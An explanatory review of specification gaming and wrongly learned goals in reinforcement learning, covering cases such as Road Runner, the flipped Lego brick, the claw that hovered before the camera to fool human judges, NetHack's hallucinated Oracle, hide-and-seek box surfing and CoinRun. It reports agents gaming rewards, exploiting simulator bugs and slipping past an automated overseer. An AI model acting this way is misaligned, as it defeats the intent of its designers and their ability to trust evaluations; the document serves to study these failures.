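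### Road Runner: dying to stay on the first level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the Coyote chases the player, who earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. The intended goal is to stay alive and get through the levels, and the proxy reward is the score. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit", which it credits to earlier work by Bellemare and colleagues. The agent gets itself killed at a precise moment, and the game makes it repeat part of Level 1. It earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

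The Road Runner exploit resembles the boat's circling in the lagoon, but differs in a way that affects how to fix it. In CoastRunners, according to OpenAI, no boat could have scored as much by completing the course. In Road Runner, dying raises the agent's score only while the agent is bad at Level 2. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning a policy that is better than all similar policies but not the best one, and they say a human player would never get stuck there. A more skilful agent should therefore abandon the Road Runner exploit on its own, whereas a more skilful boat would just circle more efficiently.

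Saunders and colleagues were testing whether human oversight could stop an agent from ever doing certain things during training, not trying to improve its score. In Road Runner, they chose to prevent the agent from losing a life on Level 1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the game at reduced speed. Whenever the agent was about to let the Coyote catch it, the person replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A second network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over at full speed.

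This blocking cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 50. An early version of the automated overseer failed after a long period of apparent success, when the agent found a way of dying that the overseer did not recognise. Correcting mistakes in the overseer's training data mostly fixed this. Saunders and colleagues also tried a large penalty for dying with no blocking after the human phase, but those agents still died occasionally.

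The overseer tried to block the exploit but did not change the scoring, so the agent still stood to gain from any death that the overseer failed to prevent. Another fix would have been to stop awarding points for replayed parts of Level 1, which would have removed the agent's reason to die.

### The Lego block that turned over

Rewards are harder to design for simulated robots than for games, because robot tasks have no ready-made score. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another within 7.5 seconds. The obvious reward is 1 point for stacked bricks and 0 for everything else. But an arm that starts with random movements will hardly ever stack two bricks by accident, and in their experiments agents with only this reward did not learn the task.

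Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for partial success. The agent received 0.125 when its fingers were close to the first brick, 0.25 when it had grasped the brick and 1 when it had stacked it. The program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, on the assumption that the arm must then be holding it. When they added only the grasping reward, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reaching reward made this much faster, but the arm still got no further than grasping. It learned to stack only when they also added a reward that rose smoothly as it brought the held brick closer to the other one.

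The paper describes several failures that came before this design. Sometimes the arm learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. Sometimes it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because stacking would have lost it the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In one case it turned the brick over instead of lifting it, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. The original report of this famous example is half a sentence in the paper and a video.

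Krakovna and colleagues add in their 2020 retelling that the reference point was the bottom face of the brick. When the brick lies the right way up on the table, that face is at table height. Turning the brick upside down puts the face on top without lifting the brick. The intended goal was a stack, but the proxy reward was the height of that face, so the agent could exploit it by flipping the brick over.

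Accounts of the case disagree about its source. Shah and Krakovna use it as a quiz question in *AGI safety course workbook*, a Google DeepMind exercise sheet, and give the source as an "OpenAI gym bug report (2018)". But the case was already in print in 2017, and Krakovna and colleagues correctly credit Popov in their 2020 retelling. Shah and Krakovna may have confused it with a 2018 case in which a simulated arm was supposed to slide a block across a table and moved the table instead. The workbook is closer to the original in one respect, because it says that the bottom face had to be above a threshold, which fits the 3-centimetre test, whereas the 2020 retelling describes a reward for height in general.

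The immediate fix is to measure the height from a better point. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of success, in which the brick's top face must also be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. They add that it is easy to leave out one of these conditions. Popov and colleagues also reduced the need for partial rewards, which leaves the designer fewer quantities to get wrong. They started some training episodes with the brick already in the gripper, so that the arm could come across the final reward by chance.

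### The claw that seemed to hold a ball

When a reward is hard to write, people can judge the behaviour instead. OpenAI proposed human feedback as a remedy after CoastRunners, and half a year later it published a method with DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of 1- to 2-second clips of an agent and asked which was better. A neural network called the reward predictor learned to give higher rewards to the clips people preferred, and the agent trained on the predicted rewards. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

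The same method also produced one of the most widely shown exploits in the field. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that accompanied the paper by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Krakovna and colleagues cite the paper as the source, but the example appears only in the post. OpenAI shows an animation but does not report how often this happened.

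The mathematics of the method explains how it could come about. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the predictor assumes that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Suppose people prefer a real grasp to a miss 88 percent of the time (an invented figure). The predictor can match this by giving the grasp a total reward 2 points higher, since $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$. Now suppose that from the camera's angle, a hand hovering in front of the object looks exactly like a grasp. People will prefer hovering to a miss just as often, and will split evenly between hovering and grasping, so the predictor gives both the same reward. Grasping takes fine control of the fingers and hovering does not, so training is likely to produce hovering first, and switching to grasping would not increase the reward.

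The intended goal was to grasp the object, and the proxy reward was a prediction of whether people watching from one side would approve. OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators", and Dharna and colleagues use similar language. However, the agent needed no knowledge of the test, just as Ofria's digital organisms didn't, because it could learn the behaviour from a reward that was high when the hand was in a certain place.

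The team added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier for people to judge. The algorithm and the task stayed the same, but a hovering hand no longer looked like a grasp to the judges, so the predictor could learn the difference from their comparisons. OpenAI says the lines dealt with this particular problem, but warns more generally that the method is only as good as the evaluators' sense of what looks right.

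The claw example is not in the paper, which reports a different failure in the Atari game Pong. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. Some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. A program made the comparisons from the true score in this test, so human misjudgment did not cause the failure. The predictor had been trained only on play from an early, unskilled agent and had captured only part of what mattered. The fix was to keep collecting comparisons as the agent improved, as the method normally does.

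### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its target

The most recent of these cases, in which a language model replaced the human judge, involves NetHack, a text-based dungeon game. The player has to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Success is so rare that researchers usually train agents on the game's score instead, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. But Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of making progress.

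In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried to give agents some common sense about the game NetHack. They showed pairs of short messages from the game to Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, and asked it which message was the better sign. A reward model then learned from these preferences, using the same formula as in the work with human judges. Agents trained on the learned reward, alone or together with a reward from the game. An agent trained on the learned reward alone reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It killed more monsters and survived longer, while the agent trained on the score tended to rush down into levels that were too dangerous for it.

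To discourage repetition, Klissarov and colleagues divided the reward for a message by $N^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the episode. A similar rule would make circling the lagoon score lower than racing in the invented boat example. With $\beta = 1$, the circling boat would get 10 points for its first hit on a target, 5 for the second and 3.3 for the third. Its total would fall from 284 to about 70, compared with 157 for racing.

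The precaution did not help against a different kind of exploit. In the Oracle task, the environment gives 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent was meant to explore the dungeon and reach her. Instead, it killed and ate a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees other creatures in constantly changing shapes. The agent stayed near a monster until that monster happened to look like the Oracle, and the environment counted the task as complete. The success test evidently relied on what the game displayed rather than on which character was there. Checking the game's internal record of the Oracle's position would fix this.

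Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". The agent played sensibly and in a fairly humanlike way when trained only on the language model's reward, but when the reward for the Oracle was added, it got the 50 points without doing the task. Klissarov and colleagues reported a success rate of about 30 percent in their 2023 paper, and Dharna and colleagues put it at 40 percent. Both figures include hallucinated Oracles as successes, so they are a poor measure of how well the agent could explore the dungeon.

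No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without learning from human demonstrations, which Klissarov and colleagues attribute to the extremely sparse reward. An agent that dies after a few levels never receives the 50 points, whether for a real or an imagined Oracle, so it has no success to reinforce. The shortcut was also available to earlier agents, but to use it a player must survive long enough to find the right monster, kill it, eat it and then live through an encounter with another one. The language model's reward favoured survival and killing monsters, which probably gave the agent enough chances to stumble on the sequence and learn it.

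## OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents against each other in simulated hide-and-seek. Unlike the fixed games and tasks in the last section, this one became harder for each team whenever the other improved. The agents learned to build forts and to climb into them with ramps. Later they learned to ride across the arena on boxes, which ordinary physics would not allow. Some teachers present the experiment as a success for reinforcement learning and others as a case of specification gaming.

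### The rules of the game

The game takes place in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how solid bodies move and collide. Each arena has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. The agents are spheres that can push themselves in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the nearest object, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

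A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps the hiders receive

$$r_{\text{hiders}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if all hiders are hidden} \\ -1 & \text{if a seeker sees any hider} \end{cases}$$

and the seekers receive the opposite, $r_{\text{seekers}} = -r_{\text{hiders}}$. The reward belongs to the team, so one careless hider costs all of them a point. Agents also receive −10 if they go too far outside an 18-metre square. They earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

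Baker and colleagues used self-play, in which agents train against copies of themselves. A single policy network controlled every agent on both teams, but each agent acted only on what it could observe, including which team it was on. The opponents were therefore always about equally skilled. As agents compete, they create new problems for each other without a designer planning them, and this series of problems is called an "autocurriculum".

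### Six strategies in order

| Strategy | What the agents did | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders fled and seekers pursued them | Present from early on |
| Fort building | Hiders moved boxes together or against walls and locked them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers dragged a ramp to the fort and jumped in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there | About 110 million |
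| Box surfing | Seekers rode a box to the fort and jumped in | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders locked all the boxes before building | Later than 380 million |

The early figures are approximate. Baker and colleagues give intervals of 25, 75 and 10 million games, which put ramp defence at 110 million, but elsewhere they report that their standard setup needed 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach that stage. Their text gives no number for surf defence. TechTalks' *What happens when AI plays hide-and-seek 500 million times* (2019) puts it at 480 million. That article's figures need some caution, because it has "a couple hundred million" games between ramp use and ramp defence, where the researchers have 10 million.

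The hiders' average reward kept falling after they learned surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of three locked 36 percent more boxes than a single hider.

The evidence is better than in most of the earlier cases because the results come from three independent training runs and Baker and colleagues also varied the arena. All six strategies appeared in three settings with random walls. Without walls, the agents got no further than ramp defence, and in the simpler versions no further than the second stage. Box surfing therefore depended on the layout as well as the physics, although the researchers made these changes to study how much variety the agents needed rather than to explain surfing.

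Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Their standard setup reached it after 132.3 million games, but surfing appeared only after nearly three times as much training. If they had stopped at ramp defence, they would have published an arena with a serious physics flaw without having seen any agent surf. A test may therefore find no exploit because it was too short.

### How a seeker surfs on a box

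A locked ramp cannot be moved, but seekers can still climb it. To surf, a seeker first drags a box to the edge of the arena, next to a locked ramp. It climbs the ramp, moves onto the box, grabs it and pushes itself towards the fort. The box slides along beneath the seeker, which jumps in when it reaches the fort. The seeker gets no reward until it sees a hider, which probably helps explain why the trick took so long to learn.

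The last part of the ride works because of a shortcut in the simulation. People walk by pushing backwards against the ground, but the simulated agents have no legs, so their movement action applies a force directly to their bodies. This makes little difference on the floor, but the force also acts when an agent is off the ground. Grabbing an object attaches the agent to it, so an agent on top of an object can grab it and move them both.

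Suppose an agent of mass $m_a$ stands on a box of mass $m_b$ and pushes itself forward with a steady force $F$, while friction $f$ from the floor resists the box. A real person would push the box backwards with their feet as hard as they pulled it forwards with their hands. The two forces would cancel, and the acceleration $a$ would be zero:

$$\text{Real world:}\quad (m_a + m_b)\,a = F - F = 0$$

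$$\text{Simulator:}\quad (m_a + m_b)\,a = F - f$$

In the simulator nothing pushes back on the box, so agent and box speed up together whenever $F$ is greater than $f$.

Baker and colleagues left surfing in and counted it as the fifth strategy. Only the hiders' habit of locking boxes limited it. A designer could fix the physics without changing the reward, either by applying an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on or, more simply, by preventing agents from grabbing a box beneath them.

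### Running away, and ramps that went through walls

The agents had found a cruder exploit in an early version of the arena, which had no outer boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run away backwards behind it forever, and "would always win". Packt Hub's summary of the work says this happened "in rare cases" and describes the hiders carrying a box. Baker and colleagues also mention boxes. Both claims about frequency may be right, since a hider that has learned the trick could win every time even if few hiders learn it, but none of these sources gives a count.

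Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. This must be the −10 in the published rules. Baker and colleagues do not specify whether the penalty applies once or at every step, but it presumably applied at every step. A hider that stays out of sight outside the arena for all 144 steps gets 144 points before any penalty. A single deduction would leave it with 134, so running away would still score well. A deduction at every step would leave it with −1,296, far worse than the −144 it would get for standing in full view.

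Hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. OpenAI's post on the experiment, as Dharna and colleagues quote it, attributes this to MuJoCo's contact physics. Physics engines calculate movement in short time steps and often let solid bodies overlap a little before pushing them apart, so a well-aimed push can sometimes force one body through another. Packt Hub reports that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

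Baker and colleagues report no fix for either ramp exploit. In a simpler arena they built for illustration, agents lost reward for taking an object outside. That penalty would discourage hiders from pushing ramps through walls, but ramps could still pass through them.

### A flaw in the reward or in the environment

The researchers had hoped for strategies like forts, ramps and ramp defence. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers wanted creative strategies that a human player might also try, without help from faults in the physics engine. Yet the reward for surfing was not obviously wrong, because seekers are supposed to see hiders, and a seeker that has surfed into a fort does see them. The CoastRunners boat, by contrast, scored well because the points measured the wrong thing, and it did so without violating its game's physics.

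Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping groups on this basis. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the usual fix is to change it. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has a bug or lacks a constraint, so the usual fix is to change the environment. The evolved radio also exploited its surroundings, though its fitness function was flawed too.

One way to make the distinction more exact is to ask what would happen in the environment the designers had in mind. Let $J(\pi, T)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns when the environment follows the rules $T$, with the reward function and the opponents held fixed. Call the actual rules $T$ and the rules that the designers imagined $T^*$. An unwanted policy $\pi_u$ has beaten the intended policy $\pi_i$ in training, so $J(\pi_u, T) > J(\pi_i, T)$. Then

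$$\text{reward flaw:}\quad J(\pi_u, T^*) > J(\pi_i, T^*)$$

$$\text{environment flaw:}\quad J(\pi_u, T^*) < J(\pi_i, T^*)$$

Box surfing and pushing ramps through walls both come from flaws in the simulated environment. If the simulator handled the forces on a box correctly, a seeker standing on one could not move it, and would lose a point at every step in which the hiders stayed hidden. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the reward was at fault, since more realistic water would not stop the boat from circling.

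Running away is harder to classify because it depends on what the designers imagined. They may have assumed an enclosed space, in which case the runaway hiders won only because the walls were missing, which is an environment flaw. But perhaps they pictured an open plain, since that is what they built. Running away would then beat hiding even in the environment they had in mind, and the flaw would be that the reward didn't discourage hiders from going out of reach. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the researchers fixed both the environment and the reward. A large enough penalty at every step has much the same effect on a trained agent as a wall.

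Dharna and colleagues accept that the boundary between environmental weaknesses and reward flaws is "fuzzy", and they classify each case by how it was fixed. They put the runaway hiders under environmental weaknesses because the fix changed the environment as well as the reward. They treat a case from StarCraft II the same way. Agents there learned to run out of the area in which the research software could control them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought the battles competently, so the rewards went up. The researchers fixed this by changing how the area's boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues write that they would have classed the case as a reward flaw if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving.

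This rule is easy to apply, but it makes the classification depend on which fix a programmer happened to choose, even though the agents' behaviour and the reason it worked would have been the same either way. Asking what the designers imagined keeps the cause separate from the fix, but requires knowledge that published accounts often leave out. Under Krakovna and colleagues' wider use of "specification", both kinds of flaw count as specification errors, so the question does not arise.

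The choice of repair still matters in practice because a solid wall stops every agent, however skilled, while a penalty leaves the exploit available. The penalty works only if it is larger than the reward from the exploit, as the difference between 134 and −1,296 points shows.

### The same experiment as evidence of capability

Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether competition under simple rules could teach agents skills that people would recognise; they did not set out to study specification gaming. They offered the six strategies as evidence that competition could teach such skills. OpenAI wrote that some of these were strategies "we did not know our environment supported", and suggested that this kind of training might one day produce "extremely complex and intelligent behavior". Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing had surprised the team and was exciting when it happened.

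Some university courses have covered the experiment. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction* (Leroy, 2020), a set of lecture slides, presents it alongside the basic equations of reinforcement learning. Computer science students Ortega and Rodríguez (2019) wrote a report on it, with the same title, for a course on advanced AI techniques.

There is strong evidence that the agents were capable inside the game, but the evidence is much weaker outside it. Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared them with agents starting from scratch and agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks, including one that involved finding a box, locking it and returning to the start. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for novelty at keeping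 count of boxes that had disappeared behind walls. They also learned to build a shelter round a cylinder a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although they had built forts in millions of games. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too entangled with the original game to be easily reused.

Part of the headline result also depends on exploits. Without the error in the physics, the seekers could not have surfed and the hiders would have had no need for surf defence. The agents would presumably have stopped at four strategies, as the team had originally expected. Yet in their discussion, Baker and colleagues list surfing among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid, and refer readers to the literature on AI safety and on surprises in digital evolution.

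### Whether surfing is specification gaming at all

Surfing satisfies the literal objective. If the designers only wanted seekers to win under whatever rules the simulator enforces, it also achieves the intended outcome and is good play. It is specification gaming if they also wanted the seekers to play by ordinary physics, even though the reward didn't include that requirement.

Researchers' surprise at a strategy does not settle whether it is specification gaming. In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues scattered food in the arena and rewarded hiders for keeping seekers away from it. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, and walled them in with boxes. This kept the food safe without breaking any physical law. The researchers found the strategy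 "completely surprising" but welcomed it as further evidence of complex behaviour.

The stated aims of Baker and colleagues are a better guide to whether surfing is specification gaming. They describe the work as a step towards agents with "physically grounded and human-relevant" behaviour, and they chose a high-fidelity physics engine for that reason. A real robot that had learned to surf would climb onto a box and fail to move it. Judged by the research goal, surfing is specification gaming, made possible by a flaw in the environment. This makes it an awkward example of outer misalignment, since the reward described the aim of the game well.

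The runaway hiders broke an unwritten rule about where people play hide-and-seek, not a law of physics, since a person could also pick up a large box and run away behind it. In some of the arenas without walls, hiders also ran away and used boxes as moving shields. Baker and colleagues called this a less sophisticated strategy, but they counted carrying the box out of the arena as an exploit.

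## Controlled experiments with wrong rewards and wrongly learned goals

In most of the cases so far, researchers came across an exploit by accident and then tried to explain it. Their explanations for the evolved radio and the circling boat, for example, are plausible but untested. In a controlled experiment, researchers build in the flaw themselves, change one condition at a time and compare the results. They also decide on the intended goal in advance, so they can measure how far an agent falls short of it. But because they planted the flaw, the experiment doesn't measure how often such flaws arise by accident.

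Some of these experiments give agents a wrong reward on purpose. Others give them a correct reward but train them only in situations where pursuing a different goal would earn just as much.

### Nine rewards that were wrong on purpose

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used four simulations to study whether more capable agents exploit a wrong reward more than less capable ones. Depending on the simulation, agents control a few self-driving cars among human drivers, tighten or relax social distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, fly a plane over a river in the Atari game Riverraid, or give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

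Each simulation had a "true reward" that represented the intended goal, and one or more proxy rewards that differed from it. The agents trained only on a proxy, and the true reward was used only to measure the result. The proxies were wrong in one of three ways. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives one of them too little or too much weight. A proxy with an ontological error measures the same concept by a different quantity, such as average speed instead of journey time. A proxy with an error of scope measures the right quantity over too small an area.

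| Simulation | What was wrong with the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
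| COVID | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk in place of expense | Ontological | Yes | No |

In the third row, which is the easiest to follow, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, and the proxy rewards a high average speed. Suppose that 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and that each has 2 kilometres to go (the numbers are invented). If the ramp car merges, everyone slows to 20 metres per second and each journey takes 100 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 can drive at 25 metres per second, so the average speed rises to 23.75 even though one car is standing still. Those 19 journeys take 80 seconds each, but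 if the ramp car is still waiting when the simulation ends after 1,000 seconds, the average journey time has risen from 100 seconds to at least 126.

Pan and colleagues found that small policy networks controlling self-driving cars learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp.

### What changed as the agents grew

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulation. As networks grew, the proxy reward tended to rise, and in five of the nine tasks the true reward fell. In four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size, and the agents' behaviour usually changed at the same point. They call this a phase transition, by analogy with water turning to ice. In the traffic simulation, someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging smoothly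 and had no warning that the next size up would behave differently.

Larger networks do not always make better agents, so the researchers tested three other measures of capability, each in one simulation. When the traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward hardly changed but the true reward fell. More COVID testing gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid with the smoothness requirement underweighted, both rewards rose at first, but the true reward fell as training continued. The table records no fall for this task, presumably because it refers to network size rather than training time.

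The insulin and COVID results depend more on what counts as the intended goal. The larger insulin networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. At those prices a visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, and the larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the visits it avoided. A patient with good insurance might call the same behaviour an improvement. The larger COVID networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their behaviour was worse only because the true reward included the political harm of restricting people before they could see a reason for it.

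A wrong proxy can be hard to spot. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent, once early in training and once at its highest proxy reward. In most cases where agents exploited the proxy, the correlation was strongly positive, though lower in the trained agent than in the early one. Only the average-speed proxy gave a negative correlation. A designer who checked a proxy against the early agent's behaviour would therefore often have approved it.

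They also tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared an unknown policy's actions with those of a small, trusted one and raised an alarm if the two differed too much. A detector that guesses at random rates a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one half the time. The best detector did so 88.9 percent of the time, for agents that changed lanes too freely, but every detector they list fell below 60 percent on at least one task.

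Pan and colleagues chose the wrong rewards for the nine tasks themselves, so the share that caused trouble, five out of nine, may not hold in general. The shooting penalty in Riverraid was harmless, since agents that survived longer also passed more checkpoints and scored more points. But some of those agents also found an accidental bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so they earned reward for surviving without flying anywhere.

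### Keys and Chests

A correct reward can still leave an agent with the wrong goal. Matthew Barnett proposed a simple game to demonstrate this in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it two years later. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It automatically picks up each key it reaches and can carry any number of them. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

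In training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. Barnett expected that an agent heading for the next key would then nearly always run into a chest, so it could do well by learning only to collect keys. In the test, keys are plentiful and chests are scarce. He compared this to the human appetite for calories, which people still crave even though they are no longer scarce.

Langosco and colleagues adapted a game from Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates each level. They trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys and tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the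 top right corner of the screen.

This is milder than the outcome Barnett had in mind, an agent that collects many keys and opens few chests or none. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", but give no failure rate for this experiment. A graph shows that the agent earned much less in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but chests are rarer and harder to reach in the test mazes, which could explain part of the gap. The agent's detours for useless keys are therefore better evidence of a wrong goal than its lower score.

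### Two goals with the same training record

The two goals can lead to different behavior even in a corridor of numbered squares. Suppose the agent starts at square 0 and moves one square per step. One policy, the key collector, fetches every key, opens any chest it passes on the way and looks for more chests only when no keys are left. The other, the chest opener, fetches only as many keys as it can use and takes the shortest route.

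The training corridor has keys at squares 2 and 8 and chests at squares 4, 6, 10 and 12. The test corridor has keys at squares 2, 4, 8 and 12, and its two chests are in the other direction, at squares −4 and −6.

| Corridor | Policy | Route | Chests opened at steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Key collector | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 4 and 10 |
| Training | Chest opener | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 4 and 10 |
| Test | Key collector | 2, 4, 8, 12, −4, −6 | 28 and 30 |
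| Test | Chest opener | 2, 4, −4, −6 | 12 and 14 |

In training, the two policies take the same steps and earn the same reward, which is the maximum possible with two keys. No learning algorithm could distinguish between them using only this corridor, however accurate the reward. In the test, they first differ at square 4, where the chest opener turns back with two keys and the key collector goes on to fetch two more that it cannot use.

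The effect on reward depends on the time available. If the episode ends after 20 steps, the key collector gets nothing and the chest opener gets the full reward. Without a time limit, both eventually open two chests. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so the 16 wasted steps reduce the total reward by only about 1.6 percent. When time is plentiful, an agent with the wrong goal can score almost as well as one with the right goal, and a test that measures only the score might miss the difference.

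### CoinRun and the coin that moved

CoinRun is a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

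An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it somewhat less often, even when the coin had never moved in training. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that nearly all of their successes were accidents.

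Langosco and colleagues then mixed some levels with a randomly placed coin into the training. When just 2 percent of levels were like this, the agents were far more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more such levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents learned to collect the coin wherever it was, even when its position in training varied only within the last 20 percent of the level. In both experiments the reward function stayed the same and only the levels changed, which is strong evidence that the training levels, not the reward, caused the failure.

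*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes another approach. Its agent kept learning on the test levels without receiving any reward there, and the paper reports that the agent generalized to the correct goal. This problem is slightly easier than the one Langosco and colleagues studied, because their agents never saw a test level during training.

Even "go to the end of the level" may be too simple a description of what the CoinRun agents learned. Their networks had two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. If the actor had been aiming for what the critic valued, the agent should have stopped there. Apparently,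 the critic had learned to value the wall, the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

### Cheese in the corner, and a choice between colour and shape

Langosco and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the agent was a mouse in a maze. In the first, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it to random places in the test, the mouse still went to the upper right corner.

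They then varied how far the cheese could be from the corner in training, using regions of up to 16 squares in size. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but the improvement was slow. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese and the training data therefore contained evidence against the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. In CoinRun, by contrast, a few unusual levels made a large difference.

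In the second maze experiment, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not learn to go to a fixed location instead. In the test mazes, it had to choose between a yellow gem, which had the right colour, and a red line, which had the right shape. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in a sample of 102, not counting cases in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

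This is a weaker example of a wrongly learned goal than the others. The designer clearly still wanted the coin when it was in the middle of a level, but nobody had decided whether "yellow line" meant something yellow or something line-shaped. As Langosco and colleagues note, going to the gem is a failure only if the designer wanted lines. The experiment still shows that when the training data fit more than one goal, agents can prefer one quite consistently, as these did with colour over shape. Researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias.

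### Shields after the monsters have gone

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues varied only the length of training episodes. Their agent moves around a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield when caught, it loses no points, and the shield and the monster are both destroyed. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

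Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps and others on 100 or 200, and all were tested on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes rarely experienced a grid without them. In the test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

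A shield, like a key in Keys and Chests, is useful only as a means to something else. The agents trained on short episodes had earned points for picking up apples but never for picking up shields. Training included the information needed to tell the two apart, but the agents did well enough without using it.

### Chopping down the last tree

In another grid world by Shah and colleagues, the agent caused the change in its surroundings itself. It earns a point for every tree it chops down. There are at most ten trees, and new ones grow faster when more are standing. With $n$ trees left, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

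$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

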